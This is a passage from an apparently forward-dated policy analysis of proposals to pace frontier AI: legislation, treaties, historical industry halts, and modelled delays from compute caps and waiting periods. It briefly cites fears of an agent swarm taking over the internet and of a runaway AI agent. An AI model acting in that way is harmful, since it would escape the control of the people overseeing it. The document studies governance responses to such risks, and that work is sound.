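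Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to make a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in Europe. This could delay adoption there, but the company could continue training and selling the model elsewhere.

A new federal law might weaken the state rules through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. OpenAI proposed federal rules shortly before Anthropic published its own proposal in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal spelled out preemption much more fully than the thresholds, measurements and assessors that the system would need. Congress could therefore pass an AI safety law that left companies with fewer obligations than before. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and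 Mowshowitz agrees. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every AI rule.

### Proposals for a longer delay

In November, Amodei outlined a bill with five principles, which Parekh summarizes. Three of them would mostly produce information. A company would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government or licensed testers would examine the model and could block its training or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the company, much as bank supervisors do. These three principles would delay a model only if someone found a problem and acted on it.

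The other two principles limit speed directly. One is the waiting period, which a government agency could extend "substantially" beyond the first 60 to 90 days. The other is a set of capability thresholds, which a company could not cross until its safety and security had improved to match. The delay at a threshold has no fixed length, so it could be much longer than the waiting period if alignment turned out to be hard. There could also be no delay if the people judging a company's safety were easily satisfied.

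Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and Lotz reported that these limits would evolve over time. The proposal includes no number, so nobody can yet say how much delay it implies. A limit that rose every few months might only make progress smoother, while one that stayed near the human level for ten years would resemble the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

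The ten-year delay in Plan A, the policy behind the *AI 2040* scenario, depends on an agreement between the United States and China. In August 2026, members of the same group asked what the US government could do before it had one. Lifland and colleagues gave four options, and thought the government could require some form of pacing almost immediately:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving frontier models, for instance by using all their compute to serve customers. This is a stopgap until better rules are ready.
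2. **Minimum shares of compute.** Companies use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish in full.
3. **A wait before AI research.** Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier.
4. **A risk limit.** Outside assessors estimate how dangerous each company's activities are, and the government sets a maximum.

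The minimum shares would leave at most 5% of compute for everything else, including capabilities research. Anthropic's safety research gets roughly 3% to 4.5% of its compute, so the 25% minimum would increase that share at least fivefold. Under the publication rule, auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company that mislabeled a project that improved capabilities would have to give the results to its rivals.

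The risk limit is the group's ideal. In its example, a company would have to keep existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) below 1% per month. A company that stayed just under this limit for a year could still impose a risk of about 11%. The group also warns that risk estimates are subjective, which makes this option vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

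The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wants to stop AI development rather than slow it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the institute, sets out a draft treaty that would be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.

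Countries would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers typically achieve around 40% of that in training. At that rate, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the level that requires monitoring and about five years to reach the banned level. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore do some unapproved training, but could not plausibly build a frontier model in secret.

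Better algorithms would let developers get more capability from the same compute, so the treaty also restricts some AI research. This is probably harder to enforce than the limits on chips, since researchers can work on ideas without a data center. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until people can build superintelligence safely, "potentially decades". They acknowledge that the political will does not exist. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a similar moratorium two years earlier, modeled partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and no government adopted it.

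| Proposal | What it would hold back | Intended length |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days per model at first |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Models whose safety has not kept up | Until safety improves |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | How far superintelligence surpasses people | No number |
| AI Futures Project's US wait | Use of a new model for AI research | Perhaps 9 months per model |
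| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Superintelligence | 10 years |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | Potentially decades |

The lengths are not directly comparable. A nine-month wait for each model could delay superintelligence by less than nine months, because researchers can keep working with older models, or by more, because the wait may apply to several models in succession.

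### Talks between the United States and China

The two longest delays depend on Chinese cooperation, which the US and Chinese governments have only begun to discuss. They held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

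A hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It would not limit how much AI training either country does, but governments that regularly exchange incident reports may find it easier to discuss limits later.

American advocates of pacing disagree about what to offer China. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping advanced chips away from it, and Mowshowitz supports three export-control bills. Keeping chips from China would protect the US lead, making it easier for American companies to slow down. But it also gives China reason to suspect that a joint slowdown is meant to preserve its disadvantage. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the US lead, which should make the treaty more attractive to China but much harder to accept in Washington.

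Lifland and colleagues think the United States could start a delay alone without simply letting China win the race. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, and may steal models and algorithms. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This argument supports a modest delay better than a long one, because Chinese developers also have their own ideas.

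### What the public wants

Even before the incidents of 2026, most Americans told pollsters that they favored slower AI development. When Gallup asked 3,128 US adults in spring 2025 to choose between two policies, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 US adults that autumn, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it.

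The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it may have chosen questions that favor its position. The wording of both polls also makes caution easy to choose. Few people will reject safety rules in the abstract, and neither poll included a question about what people would give up for safety, such as better medicines or a lead over China.

Reuters/Ipsos conducted a poll from September 17 to 20, 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's first pause. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The article does not give the exact questions or the sample size. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

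Gallup asked about keeping safety rules at the cost of speed, whereas Reuters/Ipsos asked whether slowing down would itself be good, so the drop from 80% to 55% does not mean that the incidents made people less cautious. A closer comparison for the 55% is a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, which estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose one. These questions differ too, but the results suggest that support for slowing down was already at about half and has not risen sharply. The incidents may have made people hold the same opinion more strongly, which a yes-or-no question would not measure.

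### Does opinion become law?

Politicians respond to the issues that decide votes, and AI safety has not been one of them. Through 2025, very few Americans named AI when Gallup asked them for the country's most important problem. Politicians risk very little by ignoring a view that 55% of voters hold but few vote on.

Data centers are a more immediate concern for many voters. Their electricity demand and effect on utility bills have drawn opposition across the country, and The Straits Times described the backlash as a challenge for Republicans before the midterm elections. Trump still supported rapid construction when he announced the Accord. If local opposition blocks enough data centers, it could slow AI development even though most opponents are not worried about misalignment. The slowdown would then depend on where power is scarce rather than on which models are dangerous.

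AI executives and investors also spend heavily on politics. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. Brockman also backed Leading the Future, which launched that August with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Companies that endorse pacing in general may therefore still fund opponents of a particular bill. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports regulation, but the side that wants fewer rules started with about five times as much money.

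Democrats did well in the November 2026 midterms, which Parekh called a "blue wave". Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift, and reports growing calls for restrictions on AI development. But the president's party has lost seats in the House of Representatives in almost every midterm since the Second World War, so the result is weak evidence of voters' views on AI.

Even if Congress passed a bill to limit the pace of AI, Trump could veto it until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes. The parties already cooperate to some extent on AI oversight. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Nolan mentions, would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. An overseer could later enforce a waiting period, but creating one is easier to agree on than slowing down an industry.

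The time it takes to pass and implement a law may be a bigger obstacle than winning the votes. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. California's SB 53 was quick for legislation, but it still took about a year from introduction to taking effect. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in 2025. If Congress introduced a pacing bill in January 2027 and moved as fast as California, the law would take effect around January 2028. In September 2026, Amodei feared that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, well before such a law would take effect.

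Legislatures can move much faster in an emergency. The US Patriot Act became law within 45 days of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Those attacks killed almost 3,000 people on live television, while the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, and many politicians still know little about it. Legislatures would probably pass a law to slow AI that quickly only after an incident much more like September 11 than the Hugging Face attack.

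## How did other industries respond to visible danger?

When other industries faced visible danger, they halted work for a few months to several decades. Six cases give a rough idea of how long such halts last and what ends them.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped, and who stopped it | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline, 1925 | Deaths of refinery workers | Sales, by the supplier | About 1 year | A committee found no good grounds for a ban |
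| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Early gene-splicing experiments | Some experiments, by the scientists | 7 months | A conference agreed on safety rules |
| New US nuclear reactors, 1979 | Three Mile Island accident | New operating licenses, by the regulator | About 1 year, but no new construction permits until 2012 | New safety rules, and much later government support |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Accidents at government laboratories | Federal funding, by the White House | 38 months | A new review process |
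| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | A cheap new editing tool, CRISPR | Pregnancies from edited embryos, by scientists and national laws | Still largely in force | Nothing so far |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Two crashes that killed 346 people | All passenger flights, by aviation regulators | 20 months in the US | New software and pilot training |

These are the lengths of the halts. The technology itself may have arrived later by a quite different amount.

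### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms. In the early 1970s, biologists feared that it might turn harmless bacteria into ones that cause cancer or resist antibiotics, though nobody had fallen ill. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues to stop some experiments. *Trust in Science* explains that the letter covered only two types, including giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the moratorium.

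In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the research under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued official guidelines in July 1976. The riskiest permitted work required airlocks and showers, and many experiments had to use weakened bacteria, of which only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules.

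The moratorium probably delayed useful products by less than seven months. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recalled that products took longer than scientists had expected because genes turned out to be hard to manipulate. If that was the main obstacle, a few months without certain experiments made little difference.

Influenza scientists announced a 60-day research pause in 2012, after two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The pause lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

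### Pauses that wait for a new policy

Gain-of-function research gives a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn how a pandemic might start. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious in mammals. Earlier that year, government laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1.

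*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that none of these accidents involved the kind of experiment that lost its funding. Scientists had been arguing about those experiments since the H5N1 work, and the accidents gave officials an opportunity to act. A future AI incident could lead officials to adopt rules that people had already proposed for a different danger.

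The funding pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. An advisory board took 19 months to make recommendations, the White House took another eight to turn them into guidance, and the health department took 11 more to write its own rules. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause that December.

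Critics doubted that the new rules were worth the wait. The rules required, among other things, that no safer experiment could answer the same question. Epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told CIDRAP (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*) that researchers could always meet this condition by asking a narrow enough question. Similarly, AI companies could make a safety test easy to pass if they chose what it measured.

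A second halt began in May 2025, when President Trump ordered the White House to produce a stricter policy within four months and NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. The White House missed that deadline (Reason, 2025). It released the policy almost 15 months after the halt began. The policy prohibits all federal funding for such research (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Work that NIH flagged in 2025 remained suspended while agencies wrote their own rules.

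The length of a pause seems to depend partly on whether the people who can end it also lose something while it lasts. Biologists were losing their own research time in 1974, and they agreed to resume after seven months. Officials could end the 2014 pause but lost little by waiting, and it lasted more than five times as long. OpenAI and Anthropic bore the losses from their 2026 pauses and could end them, and those pauses lasted weeks. A pause that the government imposed on them could last much longer than planned, especially if its end depended on a new policy instead of a set date.

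### Two crashes before a grounding

The Boeing 737 MAX was too valuable to ground lightly. In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea after faulty software repeatedly pushed its nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond but let the model keep flying. In an analysis that became public a year later, the agency estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the problem.

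A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, bringing the death toll to 346, according to PBS's *FAA clears Boeing 737 Max to fly again* (2020). Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days. The FAA's own estimate of future deaths had not been enough to ground the aircraft before then.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months, the longest for a jet in commercial aviation history, according to Reuters' *U.S. lifts Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes*. Boeing had hoped the MAX would fly again in 2019, and in January 2020 it estimated the cost at more than $18 billion. A long halt is therefore possible even when a product has great commercial value. But airlines could fly other aircraft in the meantime, and no government feared that grounding the MAX would make it lose a war.

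### The long halt in nuclear construction

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody, but about 140,000 people left the area. For about a year, the US regulator granted no new operating licenses. Utilities didn't get permission to build another reactor until 2012.

*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* uses nuclear power to argue that regulation could also hold back AI for decades while the rest of society progresses. The essay overstates the halt in the US when it says nobody built a new plant there from 1978 to 2023. Utilities finished more than 40 reactors that were already under construction, and US nuclear output more than doubled in the 1980s. France built most of its reactors in the same decade.

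The accident was also only one cause of the delay. US utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before 1979, because construction costs and interest rates were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Safety rules introduced after the accident made reactors even more expensive. A danger may therefore delay a technology much longer if it is already struggling to make money.

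### Fifty years of leaded gasoline

Leaded gasoline shows that an industry can change little even after people die. In October 1924, tetraethyl lead, an additive that made engines run more smoothly, poisoned workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, five of whom died. Ethyl Corporation, which supplied the additive, suspended sales in May 1925 while a government committee investigated.

In January 1926, the committee found no good grounds for a ban, though it warned that wider use might cause harm later and asked for more research. Sales of leaded gasoline soon resumed, and the industry paid for much of the research over the next four decades. US regulators began cutting the lead in gasoline only in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to reduce other pollution. The United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996, and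 Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Low levels of lead harmed the brains of millions of children, but this damage was harder to see than the workers' deaths because no doctor could say which child would have done better without the lead.

### Restraint without a treaty

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. At an international summit in 2015, scientists called it irresponsible to try this before it was safe and had broad public support. The same year, Congress barred the US drug regulator from considering applications for trials of heritable editing.

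In 2018, the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited. Scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Berg, who had led the 1974 moratorium, joined a call for a worldwide moratorium in 2019.

One person was able to break the norm, but the response to the experiment showed that it still had force. Few companies had much to gain from breaking it, however, because parents who want to avoid an inherited disease can often screen embryos instead. That may be changing, since an American start-up called Preventive raised $30 million in 2025 to research embryo editing.

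### What separates long halts from short ones

| Case | Commercial value | Who had to stop | Checking compliance | Visible victims | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | High | One supplier | Easy | Five dead at one plant | Other additives, such as ethanol |
| Recombinant DNA | Low at the time | A small research field | Fairly easy | None | Other experiments |
| New US reactors | Falling | Dozens of utilities | Very easy | No deaths, but a mass evacuation | Coal, and later gas |
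| Gain-of-function research | Low | A few laboratories | Easy if the government funds it | None | Safer experiments |
| Heritable genome editing | Low so far | Thousands of clinics | Hard | Few | Embryo screening |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Very high | One manufacturer and its customers | Very easy | 346 dead | Other aircraft |
| **Frontier AI** | Extremely high | A handful of developers in rival countries | Hard | Few | Older models, for most customers |

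High commercial value usually makes a halt shorter, and frontier AI has the highest commercial value of the cases compared. Of the six with high commercial value, only the 737 MAX stayed stopped for more than about a year. That halt came only after hundreds of people had died, whereas the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody.

Frontier AI would be easier to halt in one respect, because only a few companies can train the most capable models, whereas thousands of clinics handle human embryos. But the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and neither government can order the other's companies to stop.

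Anyone can see whether an aircraft is flying, but compliance is difficult to check for AI because inspectors can find a large data center far more easily than they can tell what its chips are computing.

Customers could manage with today's models during a halt, much as airlines managed with older aircraft. Those models would not satisfy a company or government that wants superintelligence before its rivals get it.

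These factors alone don't determine how long a halt lasts. Leaded gasoline had a single supplier, easy checks, visible victims and a substitute, yet its halt lasted only about a year. The burden of proof may explain why. The 1926 committee found no good grounds to ban leaded gasoline, so sales resumed. Boeing, however, had to satisfy regulators that its aircraft was safe, so the grounding continued while doubts remained. A rule that stops AI training until a company demonstrates safety could therefore cause a much longer delay than one that stops it only when an evaluator demonstrates danger.

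The scientists working on recombinant DNA raised the alarm themselves, and Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, thought this had won the public's trust. Frontier AI partly shares this advantage, since many employees of AI companies have also raised the alarm. But Berg doubted that an Asilomar-style conference could settle newer disputes, which "are often beset with economic self-interest". In 1974, scientists could agree before an industry or an organized opposition had formed, whereas AI already has both.

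### What drug companies spend on safety

Nuclear and aviation companies rarely report a separate safety budget, because safety is part of almost everything they design and maintain. Safety spending is easier to measure in drug development, because companies test each drug in stages and their trade association publishes what its members spend on each stage.

PhRMA (2022) surveyed its members and found that they spent $102.3 billion on research and development in 2021:

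| Stage | Share of spending |
|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal testing | 14.7% |
| Phase I trials | 9.0% |
| Phase II trials | 11.5% |
| Phase III trials | 28.7% |
| Approval | 4.9% |
| Trials after approval | 12.9% |
| Uncategorized | 18.2% |

Phase I mainly tests safety in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III measure whether the drug works in patients and also watch for side effects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pharmaceutical Research and Development*. Safety's share of spending is 9% if only phase I counts as safety work, and 67% if everything from phase I onward counts. Counting all of phase I and approval, plus half of phases II and III and later trials, gives about 40%. The half is a guess, and the 40% figure leaves out animal toxicity tests.

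Anthropic's 6% of research compute would have to rise nearly sevenfold to reach 40%. The one-third share that Bengio and his co-authors wanted from AI companies sounds less extreme next to that figure. Drug companies spend so much on trials because they can't sell a drug without them. The trials also cause delay, since finding out what a drug does to patients over months takes months. The whole process takes nearly 15 years, most of it spent on clinical trials.

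Accidents helped create the US system for approving drugs. In 1937, a liquid antibiotic that contained a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, a 1962 law also required companies to prove that drugs worked. The disaster helped pass the bill, but Peltzman (1973) traces its origins to Senate hearings that began in 1959 and were largely about high prices for dubious medicines.

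The effect of these laws on safety spending is less clear. According to *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, the cost of developing a new drug rose from $138 million in the 1970s to $1.3 billion in 2005, and regulation explains only part of the increase. Companies introduced fewer new drugs after 1962. Peltzman estimated that, even after counting its benefits, the 1962 law cost patients the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

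### Is restraint common?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that people often slow down valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons. Her examples include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. US regulators also banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year.

Grace thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. If work on such a valuable drug was delayed 11 years when nobody was trying to stop it, a deliberate effort to slow AI might achieve more than pessimists expect.

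Restraint does not always need a treaty, since stigma and similar national laws can be enough. Grace notes that very different countries have avoided human cloning and genetic enhancement without an explicit agreement, even though enhancement might make them more competitive.

The best objection is that few of these technologies offered anything like the economic and military gains that people expect from AI. A country loses little by giving up cloning, but the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons even though they knew the danger. The treaty banning biological weapons took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union joined the treaty, which had no inspectors to catch violations, and secretly expanded its biological weapons program anyway.

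Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) partly answers this by pointing to many strategically promising technologies that people delayed or abandoned, including some that had seemed inevitable. Grace also argues that AI likely to kill its makers has no real value to them, so they shouldn't need a treaty to stop them from building it.

Her reply works only if the people in charge believe the danger is that great. An AI executive who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% may still see an enormous potential gain. Most of the technologies on Grace's list were not yet making anyone much money when restraint began. Precedent makes some delay more plausible, but it is much weaker evidence for a delay of several years in something as profitable as AI.

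### The cases people remember

Any list of famous halts will make restraint look more common than it is. Suppose 50 technologies turn out to be dangerous, and people stop five of them for 20 months each. A historian who studies only those five will find an average halt of 20 months, while the average for all 50 is two months. Leaded gasoline is in the table partly to correct for this, but one case can't represent all the dangers that led to no halt.

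Conversely, a technology that people stopped early may look worthless now because nobody developed it. Nobody knows what heritable genome editing would be worth today if clinics had started offering it in 2015. The halt on it is still in force, so its final length is unknown, and leaving it out would make halts look shorter than they are.

What people learn during a halt can also shorten or lengthen it. Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than scientists had feared, so officials relaxed the rules within a few years. While the 737 MAX was grounded, engineers found further problems with its flight computers and wiring, which Boeing had to deal with before the aircraft could carry passengers again.

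## How much delay does each measure buy?

A rule that stops one activity for six weeks usually delays AI by less than six weeks. Developers need compute for experiments, researchers with ideas, AI agents that write code and run tests, and large training runs that turn the results into a new model. A company without one of these can usually make more use of the others. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining may therefore delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, while a lasting cap on research compute could delay them by about a year.

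Estimates of these delays come from mathematical models of AI research. They are forecasts of how much later AI would arrive if companies adopted a measure, and they don't cover whether companies will adopt it.

### From less compute to a later date

Suppose research speed depends on the compute that a company uses for capabilities research, raised to some power:

speed of research = constant × (capabilities compute)^e

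Halving the compute halves the speed if the exponent e is 1 and has no effect if e is 0. The true value is probably in between, because researchers who lose compute will drop their least promising experiments first.

The company in Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Capping that share at 15% would leave it with 15/64, or 23%, of its current research compute. If research speed scales with compute to the power of 0.5, its research would slow to 48% of its current speed, and a year's progress would take about 2.1 years.

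That exponent accounts for experiments but not for AI labor. The agents that do research also run on the company's chips, so the cap also reduces the number of agents it can run. If experiments and labor matter equally, and labor varies with the square root of compute, the exponent is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. Research speed falls to 34% of its uncapped level, and a year's progress takes about 3.0 years.

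This illustration is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's own model, but it can show how much the details matter. For example, if a company hid 6 percentage points of capabilities research, about the error Dean and Larsen expect even with strong auditing, its true share would be 21% instead of 15%. With an exponent of 0.75, a year's progress would then take 2.3 years instead of 3.0, so the company would avoid a third of the slowdown.

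The calculation also holds the company's total compute constant, whereas real companies keep adding chips. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold per year. If compute grew at that rate, a company that adopted the 15% cap in January 2027 would regain its old amount of capabilities compute about 13 months later. It would then stay roughly a year behind an uncapped company, and keeping the cap for longer would not add to the delay. To add a second year of delay, a government would have to lower the cap to about 4% or limit how many chips the company could have.

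### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project models AI research as a feedback loop. Human researchers, AI agents and experiments produce better software, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better software and more training compute produce more capable AI, which does more of the research. The group runs the model many times with different assumptions and reports the median result.

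The model tracks two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human researchers at AI research and can automate it fully. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland (2026) used the model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures and of the longer waiting period that Amodei wants in law. Dean and Larsen estimate how long a compute cap would delay the "intelligence explosion", the burst of very fast progress that they expect once AI systems do the research.

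| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by 6 weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period for each new model | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to TED-AI |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period for each new model | About 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to TED-AI |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

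Postponing pretraining has such a small effect because the company's other research continues. Staff can still run experiments and improve existing models with reinforcement learning, and the postponed run benefits from six more weeks of software improvements when it starts. The company mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but even a week would be only a sixth of the postponement.

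Pretraining may also have become less important for reaching the first milestone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough that training them further might produce a Superhuman AI Researcher without another big pretraining run.

A waiting period has more effect because it applies to one model after another. During each wait, the company still has its previous model, so it loses only the extra speed that the new one would have provided:

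days lost per model = waiting period × (1 − speed with old model ÷ speed with new model)

If each new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait for each model delays research by 2.3 days, and six such models delay it by a total of two weeks. If later models each double the speed of research, the same wait adds seven days per model, so two of them add another two weeks. I chose these numbers to match Lifland's medians, and his simulation is more complicated. But the formula shows why the delay to TED-AI is about twice the delay to automated AI research. The same wait causes more delay when progress is fast, because a two-week-old model is then much further behind the newest one.

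Lifland acknowledges that his estimate for the 60- to 90-day waiting period is generous. It assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid some of the wait by improving its models in small steps. The estimate for 14 days likewise assumes that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period of fast progress, although the company has adopted it only as an experiment.

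The cap has a much larger effect because it reduces experiments, AI labor and training at the same time, from the first day. It would remove more than three quarters of the sample company's capabilities compute. The estimated delay of about a year is close to the 13 months the company would need to regain its lost compute at fourfold annual growth. This may be a coincidence, since the group's model includes much that this simple calculation leaves out.

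All these figures are medians of wide distributions. Lifland says the uncertainty about the waiting periods is high, and Dean and Larsen call the estimate for the cap rough. The delays also can't simply be added together. A company with less compute because of a cap will produce new models more slowly, so a waiting period will delay it by fewer days.

### What would a tenfold cut do?

A variant of the same model estimates more precisely how research speed depends on compute. It gives a company a tenth of the compute for experiments, AI researchers and training, then holds the company's total compute constant. Progress is about six times slower in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

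Each year's training adds to an AI system's capability, and the amount it adds depends on the training compute and the quality of the software. When compute falls tenfold, progress immediately becomes ten times slower. Software keeps improving, though, so each unit of training compute gradually adds more. Progress partly recovers until capability and software are growing at the same rate. The slowdown is then

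slowdown = k^((λ + β)/(1 + β))

Here k is the factor by which compute falls, λ measures how strongly research effort depends on compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If ideas don't become harder to find, β is 0 and the slowdown is k^λ. If they become harder to find very quickly, software research hardly helps and the slowdown approaches k. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, the exponent is 0.75, and a tenfold cut in compute makes progress 5.6 times slower.

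A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut implies an exponent of 0.78. For the cut from 64% to 15%, this means a year's progress would take 3.1 years, with a range of 2.2 to 3.7 years. The exponent of 0.75 in the earlier illustration is close to the median, while 0.5 is slightly below the range.

The timing of the cut makes only a modest difference. If it comes two years before AI can fully automate coding, the median slowdown is about fivefold instead of sixfold, because people, who don't run on chips, still do more of the work at that point.

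An assumption about old training runs matters much more. Some models of AI progress multiply all the compute a company has ever used for training by the quality of its latest software, as if a new algorithm also improved models trained years ago. On that assumption, the same tenfold cut would reduce the speed of progress by about half or less. The sixfold estimate is based on the more realistic assumption that a new algorithm helps only with later training.

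The sixfold estimate may be too low because it leaves out the time needed to train new models from scratch. Some improvements require this, and it takes much longer with a tenth of the compute. But the estimate's parameters are not well established. The most uncertain is how fast software is improving now, and the figure for how strongly progress depends on experiments comes from a poll of AI researchers.

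### Growth in compute and the cost of ideas

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies how AI capability would be affected if companies' compute grew more slowly, for example because they couldn't afford to keep expanding so fast. It measures capability by time horizon, which is the time a person needs for software tasks that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

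In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Time horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates, and from this they derived that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizon does too.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share the same algorithms but had different amounts of training compute. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, although the rise flattened somewhat for the largest models. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

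Using OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model forecasts that AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It forecasts an 80% success rate on those tasks seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

These delays are much longer than the AI Futures Project's because slower growth delays distant milestones more than near ones. If growth halves, a milestone two years away is delayed by two years, and one six years away by six. But under a 15% cap, a company's capabilities compute falls once and then grows as fast as before, so the delay levels off. To get a delay of many years, a government would probably have to limit the growth of compute as well as its use.

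Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress depends on compute and not on labor, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by AI systems doing research. That was a reasonable simplification in November 2025. If AI labor now accounts for much of the progress, the delays they forecast are too long, since software could keep improving quickly on a fixed number of chips.

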